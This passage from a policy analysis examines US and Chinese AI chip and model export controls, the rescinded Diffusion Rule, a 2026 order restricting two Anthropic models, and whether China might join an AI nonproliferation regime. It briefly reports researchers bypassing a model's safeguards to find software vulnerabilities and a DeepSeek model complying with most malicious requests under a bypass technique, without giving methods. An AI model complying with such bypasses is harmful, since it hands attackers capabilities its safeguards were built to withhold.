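Beijing suspended the October rules for a year after Xi and President Trump met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 while trade talks continued, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licences remain in force. China also extended its suspension of a general ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but kept a ban on sales to the US military. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher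 at a Chinese trade institute, who defends the controls on national security grounds and calls the extension a sign of "goodwill and flexibility".

China also has blacklists, and in August 2026 its commerce ministry barred six US entities from dealing with any organisation or person in China, accusing them of supporting US sanctions over Xinjiang. China Daily reports that the ministry also tightened licensing for drone exports to the United States, citing national security. The ministry described these measures as "overall restrained".

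These measures weaken China's objection in principle, but some charges more than others. They weaken the complaint about overstretched security least, because China has never denied that governments may restrict dangerous exports. China can also defend its blacklist as retaliation, which is how the ministry presented the August measures. That defence works poorly for the October 2025 rules, which would have required companies in third countries to follow Chinese law even though those countries might have done nothing to China. Beijing therefore can't convincingly claim that long-arm jurisdiction is always wrong.

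This inconsistency has a benefit for a nonproliferation regime. A co-guarantor would have to run a licensing system, check who uses its exports, and track controlled goods into other countries. China already runs a licensing system, and the October rules would have required it to try tracking goods abroad. It suspended those rules so quickly that there is little evidence of whether it could enforce them.

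### A condition or a bargaining position?

One could read this language to mean that China would help limit dangerous AI only under rules that it had helped write and that did not single it out. The white paper says that the rules of "certain country blocs" cannot replace universal norms or excuse the suppression of other nations. It applies similar ideas to nuclear energy and chemicals, so Beijing did not invent them to get chips.

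On the other reading, Beijing uses this language as a bargaining position to win technology. It often ties its complaints to negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, notes that the threat of countermeasures on 17 November came days before a meeting between Xi and Trump. A two-month pause on rare-earth controls adds pressure on Washington to keep talking. Access to technology was also a theme of the first Chinese governance document, the 2023 Initiative. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* observes that the Initiative borrowed the safety language of British and American proposals while protecting China's access to AI. ChinaTalk saw room in this for both cooperation and new conflicts.

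None of the main texts (the Initiative, the Action Plan and the two ministries' statements of 17 November) makes Chinese cooperation on AI safety conditional on lifting the controls. This counts against the strictest version of the first reading but doesn't settle the question, since governments don't always publish their conditions.

Beijing did not approve large-scale H200 imports even after Washington eased licensing, which is some evidence that it did not simply want more American chips. It may instead have been holding out for better chips or chipmaking tools, or protecting Huawei from competition.

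The bargaining reading fits China's conduct on trade better, since Beijing has repeatedly paused its own controls as part of a deal. The first reading is more convincing on who writes the rules, where China's position has changed little since 2023. If so, an offer of chips might lead the commerce ministry to object less, but it would not persuade Beijing to enforce rules written in Washington.

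## What place do US rules for third countries give China?

Since January 2025, Washington has written several sets of rules on who outside the United States may use American AI chips and models. China had no part in writing them, and the chip rules treat it as the main country to exclude. The most ambitious, the AI Diffusion Rule, came close to being a nonproliferation regime run by one state.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

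The Biden administration announced the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. Its official title is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country in the world, then relaxed that requirement for some buyers. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes three tiers of countries:

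| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan and Britain | No national cap |
| Middle | Everyone else, including India, Poland, Brazil and Singapore | A cap for each country, with exceptions for trusted operators |
| Bottom | Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |

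A buyer in the top group of countries was exempt from the cap only if its ultimate parent company was also based in the group, so an Indian company's data centre in Japan didn't qualify. The buyer also had to sign a certificate, which appears in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws. The buyer promised not to pass the chips to a company from outside the group without US permission, and not to rent them to such a company for training the most advanced models. Private companies in Japan or France would therefore have had to enforce US limits on other companies' access to chips.

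Each country in the middle group had an allowance of 790 million TPP for a set period. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the allowance in chips was:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

A government could double this to about 100,000 by signing an agreement with Washington. In return, it had to align its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Each buyer could also place small orders without a licence, up to a total of 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

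These caps were tight by industry standards. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation for smuggling, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, well over twice the basic allowance for a country.

Bigger projects had to go through a scheme for trusted data-centre operators, summarised in the law firm Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). An operator based in a middle-group country could apply for "national" status and buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years. An operator based in a top-group country could apply for "universal" status and place up to 7 percent of its worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-group country. Both had to meet American security standards and report to the US government. Since a single trusted operator could buy more than six times a country's basic allowance, the cap worked mainly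 as pressure to join the scheme.

The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. This control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training. If a company trained such a model in France on chips that fell under US export law, the law also covered the weights and any version that someone later fine-tuned or compressed. Companies from the top group could keep weights in secure facilities in most countries, but not in China.

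The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. A Chinese company could therefore have removed American closed models from the control, without the US government's agreement, by releasing a more powerful open model.

### One state's regime

The Diffusion Rule had most of the parts of a nonproliferation regime: limits on passing goods to others, security standards, rewards for governments that adopted similar controls, and a group of states to be denied the goods. But it had no treaty, and the countries in the middle group had not agreed to its terms. Only the United States could move a country from one group to another. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, had the Soviet Union among its founders.

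China was in the bottom group because it was under a US arms embargo, not because of its record with AI. The group therefore included Haiti and Zimbabwe as well as North Korea.

The White House gave a security reason for the rule, keeping powerful AI from people who would use it for weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and a commercial one, having the world's AI run "on American rails". The caps served both aims, and China could share the first but would have no reason to enforce the second.

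Allies objected as soon as the rule came out. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, and the European Commission complained that the rule restricted the others' access to chips. Nvidia argued that it would weaken American competitiveness. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that countries in the middle group would turn to China for AI infrastructure. His warning was probably premature for chips, because Huawei made too few to supply many foreign buyers, but it was stronger for models, which can be copied for free.

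The Trump administration announced on 12 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. The announcement came three days before most companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department promised a replacement but withdrew a draft rule in March 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that companies spent this period unsure which parts of the old rule still applied.

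### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted two models from the American company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations for cyberdefence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

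This order was much cruder than the Diffusion Rule. It didn't divide countries into groups, so the same rules applied to a British hospital and a Chinese military laboratory. It also controlled the use of a model, whereas the Diffusion Rule had controlled copies of the weights. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe the order as the first US export control applied to an AI model.

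The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Every model Anthropic tested, including Kimi, could also write the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary. But if its tests are right, the order denied foreigners an ability that a Chinese company already offered them.

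The government lifted the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 remained restricted, according to a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models and to report serious safeguard failures quickly. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

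Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that episodes like this drive foreign customers to China. The day after the order, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone could run them without permission from abroad. Z.ai almost certainly built the model before the order, so the order influenced at most the timing and the sales pitch, though Graylin and Rosenwasser call the release a response to it. They offer better and broader evidence when they note that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a Chinese open model.

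The substitute was somewhat less capable than the original, however. CAISI's tests put GLM-5.2 about level overall with an American model from six months earlier. But customers who switched to it had a model that no government could turn off.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule to address a gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company's subsidiary could usually rent advanced chips from someone else's data centre, even though exporters had needed a licence since November 2023 to send the chips to such a subsidiary anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated that licence requirement in May.

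The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to a Chinese company. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The rule applies the same test to companies from Macau and the other countries in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed states. Officials review applications case by case.

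The rule also covers chips already in place. A data centre needs a licence if it takes on enough Chinese customers after its chips arrive. Data centres that already had enough Chinese customers when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep serving them. Otherwise they face restrictions on future exports. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next.

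"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total for such customers at one data centre, or across several that operate as a linked whole, according to Morrison Foerster. In H200s, with a TPP of 15,832 each, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

This is a small data centre by 2026 standards, but it is enough to train a capable model. A Chinese company that rented 758 H200s and ran them at 40 percent of their peak speed, a reasonable rate for training, would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. It would reach 10²⁴ operations, where the draft treaty would ban training, in about 39 days. It would match the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 in about five months, though frontier models now need far more computing power than R1 did. The US threshold for a licence is therefore looser than the treaty's threshold for a ban.

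The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted from these countries. American-owned companies there are exempt if the required reports are filed. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export-control system.

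All five countries had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle group. Under that rule, a government could earn a larger allowance by copying American controls, but the new rule relies more on threats. This may make it harder to get local officials to cooperate, and two of the five, Indonesia and Brazil, have joined China's new AI organisation.

The November rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its export classification for model weights. The June order was no longer in effect by then, so the US had detailed standing rules for chips but no comparable rule for the models trained on them.

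### A dispute over Megaspeed

The November rule followed a public fight between two members of Trump's cabinet. On 11 November, *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick over Megaspeed. Two days later, Bessent complained on television that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export-control list. He said the Commerce Department "has the pen". *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) called this an unusually public rebuke. Megaspeed has said there is no evidence it shipped chips to China illegally.

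The Commerce Department then announced the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say that someone else wrote their regulations, and this looks like an attempt to pass on either the credit or the blame.

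The dispute was more about leaks than about whether to sell chips to China. Bessent said that President Trump wanted China to get no Nvidia chips "above H100s", although the government had allowed licences for the H200 since January. On 20 November, after the rule took effect, Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Beijing, which had called the rule economic coercion, could find that somewhat reassuring, but it also had reason to question which department's promises the government would keep.

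### What would make China a rule-maker?

The biggest obstacle in the current rules is the headquarters test, which requires a Chinese company to get a licence because of where its parent is based, even if it improves its security, admits inspectors and screens its customers. A shared regime would need a test that a Chinese company could pass by its conduct. The Diffusion Rule's trusted-operator scheme is a possible model because operators qualified partly on their security and reporting, but it too was closed to companies from the bottom group of countries.

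Washington could change the test without lifting its arms embargo on China. The embargo list is convenient for chip rules, but officials don't have to use it. The Diffusion Rule gave chips their own list of favoured countries, and a later rule could treat China separately in the same way.

Sharing the decisions with China would be harder. At present the US Commerce Secretary can add a sixth country to the five in the November rule without asking any foreign government. If China helped make the rules, the two governments would have to agree on which countries were too risky, and Beijing might veto penalties against a friendly one. American companies might also need Chinese consent for some of their exports. Congress seems unlikely to accept this soon. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the November rule and called China "our foremost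 enemy" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

China would have to accept new limits too, especially on its companies' freedom to publish model weights. It has some of the administrative system needed to enforce them. Public AI services in China must pass a security assessment before release, and developers had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. That system has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing very capable models for anyone to download. Beijing would also need to test models for dangerous abilities and be willing to block the release of any that failed.

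### Does a US-only regime need China?

The United States can do a lot on its own to restrict access to advanced chips, because most of them depend on American technology. If it refused chips to a small state or a terrorist group, China could offer few replacements, because Huawei's output is small. This could change if Huawei's production grew much faster than Epoch AI expects, or if Beijing chose to supply a few favoured buyers before its own companies, since a few thousand chips could matter a lot to a small country.

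Unlike chips, a model can be released once and used everywhere. The United States can keep the weights of American models in the country and even cut off foreign users, as it did in June. But as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their weights, these restrictions delay the spread of a dangerous cyber capability by only about half a year.

Half a year gives defenders some time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tools, which was the purpose of giving Mythos 5 to selected organisations first. It helps less against biological weapons, where governments may need years to prepare. To keep a dangerous model out of circulation for longer, Washington would need Chinese companies to withhold their weights as well, and no US rule for third countries gives them a reason to do so.

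## Do the controls weaken or strengthen China's reasons to join?

China would join an AI nonproliferation regime only if it expected to do better as a member than as a competitor. The chip controls strengthen its reasons to join by making it harder for China to catch up with the United States, but they also make Beijing suspicious of any limits that Washington proposes. American experts disagree about which effect is stronger. Tighter controls could bring China in, but probably only if they held back Chinese AI much more than the present ones do and the United States also accepted limits on itself.

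### Why the controls might put China off

Anthropic's May 2026 policy memo *2028* supports both tighter chip controls and safety talks with China. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, doubts that the two are compatible. The news site Domino Theory quotes his objection that the memo never explains how deeper safety work would survive "sharper competitive denial". He added that technical safety talks would become harder if Americans publicly attributed Chinese progress to "illicit extraction, loopholes, and authoritarian ambition".

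The Chinese response partly supported his view. Anthropic released the memo on 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing to meet Xi, and Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the timing inexplicable. The newspaper treated the memo as lobbying by an expensive company worried about cheap Chinese competitors. The memo explicitly supports dialogue on safety, but its call for tighter controls overshadowed that offer, and the newspaper told readers that Anthropic had advised containment instead of dialogue.

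Some people in Beijing are also suspicious of the safety talks themselves. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology, according to a column in Jewish World Review. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser when the controls began, says in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials "naturally" regard any American proposal for limits as "a trap". If he is right, some of the distrust would exist without the chip controls. But the controls gave it a focus, and the Chinese side kept bringing them up when the two governments held their first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024.

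American statements give Beijing some reason to think that a regime would be meant to preserve the US lead. Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world", as Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Triolo's earlier essay in The Cairo Review quotes a more explicit plan from 2024 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under that plan, a coalition of democracies would cut off its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment, then offer them a share of AI's benefits if they gave up competing. China would have to accept terms it had not helped to write.

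The controls may also push China to build a chip industry that Washington cannot influence. Tech Policy Press' *The China chip strategy that is backfiring on America* argues that they helped convince Chinese companies and officials that self-sufficiency was necessary. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay for the Asia Society, adds that Chinese makers of chip equipment have improved enough to compete with American ones abroad. According to the newsletter AI Central, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have placed bulk orders for Huawei's AI chips, which drove prices up by about 20 percent.

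Anthropic answers that Beijing began its big chip programmes, including the Made in China 2025 strategy, years before the controls. It also cites an analysis in which Huawei's output falls further behind Nvidia's in 2027. There is good evidence that the Chinese government would want its own chips even without the controls. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, suggested that the Communist Party may fear depending on foreign technology that a rival could cut off in a crisis. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* also describes Beijing's limits on H200 imports as designed to keep up the push for self-reliance.

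China's policy of self-reliance predates the controls, which probably did more to change the behaviour of Chinese companies. Many of these companies wanted Nvidia's chips and now have a stronger reason to help Huawei improve.

This affects how a regime could inspect China's chips. An American company can equip the chips it sells to China with the location checks that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but Beijing would have to order Huawei to do the same. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China, especially if checks built into chips turn out to be a useful way to govern AI. He accepts that the controls might still be worth it, but wants their supporters to admit that they harm cooperation.

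### The case for maximum pressure

McGuire starts from what he thinks Beijing wants. China and the United States would both suffer if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, but China's leaders worry more about falling further behind. With a gap of only eight months, they believe they can close it. They will therefore refuse any serious limit that slows them down, and will use safety talks to ask for technology. McGuire sees three ways for Washington to change this:

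- It could loosen the controls, let China catch up, and hope that China then kept its promises and didn't use its new AI against the United States.
- It could apply "maximum pressure", closing every gap in the controls so that the American lead grew.
- It could leave things as they are and wait for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating.

McGuire rejects loosening the controls because it stakes American security on China's goodwill, and he rejects waiting because it relies on a disaster. Maximum pressure is meant to work through fear. If America's lead in AI were wide and growing, Beijing would see American AI as a grave threat and accept limits on its own AI in return for even modest limits on America's. It would also be more likely to comply, since the United States could use its superior models to detect and punish cheating. McGuire would let safety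 talks continue in the meantime but keep the chip controls off the agenda.

Anthropic argues that if Chinese companies were close behind American ones, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models quickly and skip prudent safety work. Governments would also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic wants the United States to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 and thinks safety talks have the best prospects when the American lead is large.

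The memo supports this with evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results. When US government testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

These figures are a good reason to want Chinese companies in a safety regime, but they don't show that the close race caused the poor safeguards. They may even weaken Anthropic's argument, because the companies taking fewer precautions are the ones that are behind. If pressure to catch up is the cause, a wider gap could make Chinese companies rush even more.

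Bessent gives the simplest argument that an American lead makes China more willing to cooperate. In Lawder's account of his CNBC interview, he says that the lead is why Beijing is interested in guardrails. His words quoted in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) are less clear about China's motives. "The reason we are able to have wholesome discussions with the Chinese", he said, is that "we are in the lead", which could mean only that Washington is willing to talk when it is ahead.

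### Would China negotiate or hurry?

China's leaders have so far responded to the gap by hurrying to close it. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that China had to "face up to the gap" in AI and "firmly seize the initiative". Chhabra (2025) quoted the speech in testimony to the US Senate as evidence that the Communist Party was mobilising vast resources to catch up.

McGuire could reply that he would expect this from a country only eight months behind. His argument is about a gap so wide that trying to catch up looks pointless. Nobody has seen how Beijing would behave in that situation, so Xi's speech does not refute him. But he also has to explain how Washington would get through the period before then, when the gap would alarm Beijing but could still be closed.

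McGuire's own historical example supports waiting for a crisis better than it supports maximum pressure. He writes that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow produced no substantive results until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that the two sides then signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months. The United States had been the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949 and stayed well ahead for years afterwards, yet the agreements came from a near-disaster rather than from that lead. McGuire is surely right, though, that nobody should plan on a crisis.

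The release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a more recent test. The model was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. A Chinese security analyst quoted in the memo wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. About a month later, the US and Chinese governments announced they would hold talks on AI.

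The timing fits Bessent's claim, but Mythos may have changed minds in Washington more than in Beijing. It had alarmed US officials too, and McGuire says Beijing had long wanted a regular AI dialogue. Agreeing to talk is also much easier than agreeing to a limit. After Trump and Xi met again in September, the US trade representative said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

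Events in November 2026 count against the strongest form of Triolo's argument. Two days after Beijing threatened countermeasures against the remote access rule, Trump and Xi agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). New controls therefore do not necessarily stop China from making a modest agreement on AI. But Beijing also had other reasons to keep the meeting friendly, since the talks covered roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions. It might be much less willing to overlook new controls if the agreement required it to open data centres to American inspectors.

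Washington may not be able to keep up maximum pressure for long, either. China can respond by withholding rare earths, and Triolo expects its licensing system to constrain American action for a decade. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, takes a harder line on China and regrets that the Trump administration has relaxed the chip controls, but he also writes that the rare-earth controls "spooked" Washington into a technology détente. He and Triolo disagree about the chip controls, so they are probably right about China's leverage, where they agree. McGuire's plan needs pressure to last until China gives up hope of catching up, and the United States has already backed off once.

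### Would the leader accept limits?

China would gain little security from a regime that restrained only China. McGuire recognises this when he says that Beijing would negotiate for constraints on American AI. His argument therefore depends on the United States being far ahead and still willing to slow down.

Trump's position in September 2026 seems to contradict Anthropic's expectation that a comfortable lead will make governments less afraid of regulation. He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. Asked about regulating advanced AI, he said he would "leave it exactly where it is", Mills reports, and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail.

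A different president might use a long lead as Anthropic hopes, and a government that is two years ahead can pause more safely than one that is two months ahead. But it also has less need for a treaty. Domino Theory reports that McGuire told Politico a bigger lead would let Washington develop the AI rules it thought best and then push China to adopt them. American companies might well face strict rules under that plan, but Washington could relax them whenever it liked, so Beijing would have no guarantee that they would last.

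A lead over China would not end the race among American companies. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the few companies at the frontier are all American. Each would still have competitors close behind, and would feel some of the pressure to cut corners that Anthropic attributes to Chinese competition. US regulators could set common rules for these companies more easily than two governments could agree on a treaty. That is the best reason to think a lead would help, though it would help only if regulators set those rules.

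Writing in ChinAI, Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would be safer, and cites a model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams increases the danger at low levels of capability but reduces it at higher ones. This is a reason not to assume that less competition always means more safety. However, the passage Ding quotes is about the number of teams, and Anthropic's claim is about the distance between them, so the passage doesn't settle their disagreement.

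### Does China keep its arms-control promises?

McGuire argues that China distrusts arms control and has a poor record of keeping its commitments. He cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Some of them believe the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions to Washington. These are reasonable grounds to expect Beijing to bargain hard.

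He gives no examples of broken promises, and his claim about them is too sweeping. China did supply missile and nuclear technology in ways that angered Washington, including after it began making nonproliferation commitments. But it later built a system of export controls, and it has accepted hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Cairo Review essay claims the opposite, that the United States has negotiated successfully with China on nuclear testing and proliferation. That is a little generous, because China signed the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests but, like the United States, has not ratified it.

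The chemical inspections suggest that compliance depends more on verification than on general trustworthiness. McGuire says nobody could currently verify an AI agreement with China. He expects superior American models to solve that problem, but he doesn't explain how they would find a hidden training run or distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one. Inspectors would still need access to Chinese data centres, and a wider American lead in AI might make Beijing more reluctant to grant it.

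Fear of punishment is also a poor basis for the role of co-guarantor. It might stop China from breaking a rule, but it would give China little reason to use its money and political influence to enforce that rule against others.

### A small model of China's choice

A simple model shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose China joins if:

R + B > p × V

R is the risk that China avoids by joining, including misuse by terrorists and the danger from unrestrained American AI. B is the other benefits of membership, such as trade, status and a say in the rules. The case for staying out depends on p, China's chance of catching up with the United States if it does, and V, what catching up would be worth. The numbers below are invented to show how the choice works and are not estimates of what Beijing thinks.

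| Case | R | B | p | V | R + B | p × V | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant China, present controls | 20 | 15 | 0.5 | 100 | 35 | 50 | Stays out |
| Reluctant China, tighter controls | 20 | 15 | 0.3 | 100 | 35 | 30 | Joins |
| Reluctant China, tighter controls, more distrust | 20 | 5 | 0.3 | 100 | 25 | 30 | Stays out |
| Reluctant China, tighter controls, no limits on US AI | 10 | 15 | 0.3 | 100 | 25 | 30 | Stays out |
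| Reluctant China, tighter controls, catching up matters more | 20 | 15 | 0.3 | 130 | 35 | 39 | Stays out |
| Willing China, present controls | 25 | 30 | 0.5 | 100 | 55 | 50 | Joins |
| Willing China, tighter controls, more distrust, better Chinese chips | 25 | 15 | 0.45 | 100 | 40 | 45 | Stays out |

McGuire's argument works if tighter controls sharply reduce China's chance of catching up and change nothing else. Competing is then worth 30 points to a reluctant China instead of 50, so it joins, but joining is only 5 points better than competing. China stays out if distrust makes membership look less valuable, if the regime leaves American AI unrestrained, or if a wider gap makes catching up seem more urgent.

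Triolo's argument is strongest if China was already willing to join. If Huawei's chips replace most of what the controls take away, China's chance of catching up falls only from 0.5 to 0.45. That lowers the value of competing by 5 points, while distrust lowers the benefits of joining by 15, so the tighter controls lead China to refuse when it would otherwise have joined.

Tighter controls strengthen China's reasons to join when they reduce the value of competing by more than they reduce the value of joining. Chinese models stayed close behind American ones under the controls in force during 2026, so a large fall in p would require Washington to stop much of the smuggling, remote access and distillation that help China keep up. A new rule can increase Chinese distrust in a day, even if Washington stops none of these.

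By keeping the chip controls out of the talks, McGuire gives up a possible way to get China to join. In the model, joining is worth 25 and competing 30 to the reluctant China, which faces tighter controls and distrusts the regime. If Washington offered members some relief from the controls, worth 10 points, joining would be worth 35 and China would sign. But the extra chips would also help China to catch up. If they raised its chance of doing so from 0.3 to 0.4, competing would be worth 40, and China would have a reason to leave once the chips had arrived.

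## What have the two governments agreed while the controls stayed in force?

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the United States and China agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, to hold regular talks on AI, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Washington did not publicly promise to relax the chip controls in return, and it twice tightened them within three weeks of a summit. Evidently the two governments can talk about AI while the controls stay in force. But none of their agreements limits who can obtain a dangerous model or the chips to build one.

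| Meeting | Result on AI | Form | Chip controls at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Separate official summaries | The 2022 and 2023 rules |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Similar statements in separate summaries | The same rules, with a third package just over two weeks later |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A plan for government talks on AI | Spoken announcements | H200s under licence, better chips still restricted |
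| New York, September 2026 | A US proposal for incident alerts | Remarks to reporters | As in May, and off the agenda |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Near-identical published texts | As in May |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military action, by the US account | A television interview | New limits on remote access three days earlier |

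### Geneva and Lima, 2024

At a summit in California in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, according to a Chinese summary translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs.

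*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The delegations were somewhat more mixed than that. China also sent officials from its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator, and the American delegation included people from the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls. Each side could have discussed the other's subject if it had wanted to.

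The meeting produced no joint statement and no joint project. The White House called it "candid and constructive" and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese summary was also polite but recorded a "stern stance" on American restrictions. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much as climate talks once had, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If so, Chinese diplomats had a reason to raise the controls even if they expected nothing in return.

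Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said that the two countries had never made this statement before. The official Chinese summary echoed the point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

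The Lima statement is a political commitment with no means of checking compliance. It is also narrow, because a military could keep to it and still use AI to analyse warnings of an attack or recommend a response. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines and to bring in Britain, France and Russia, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026.

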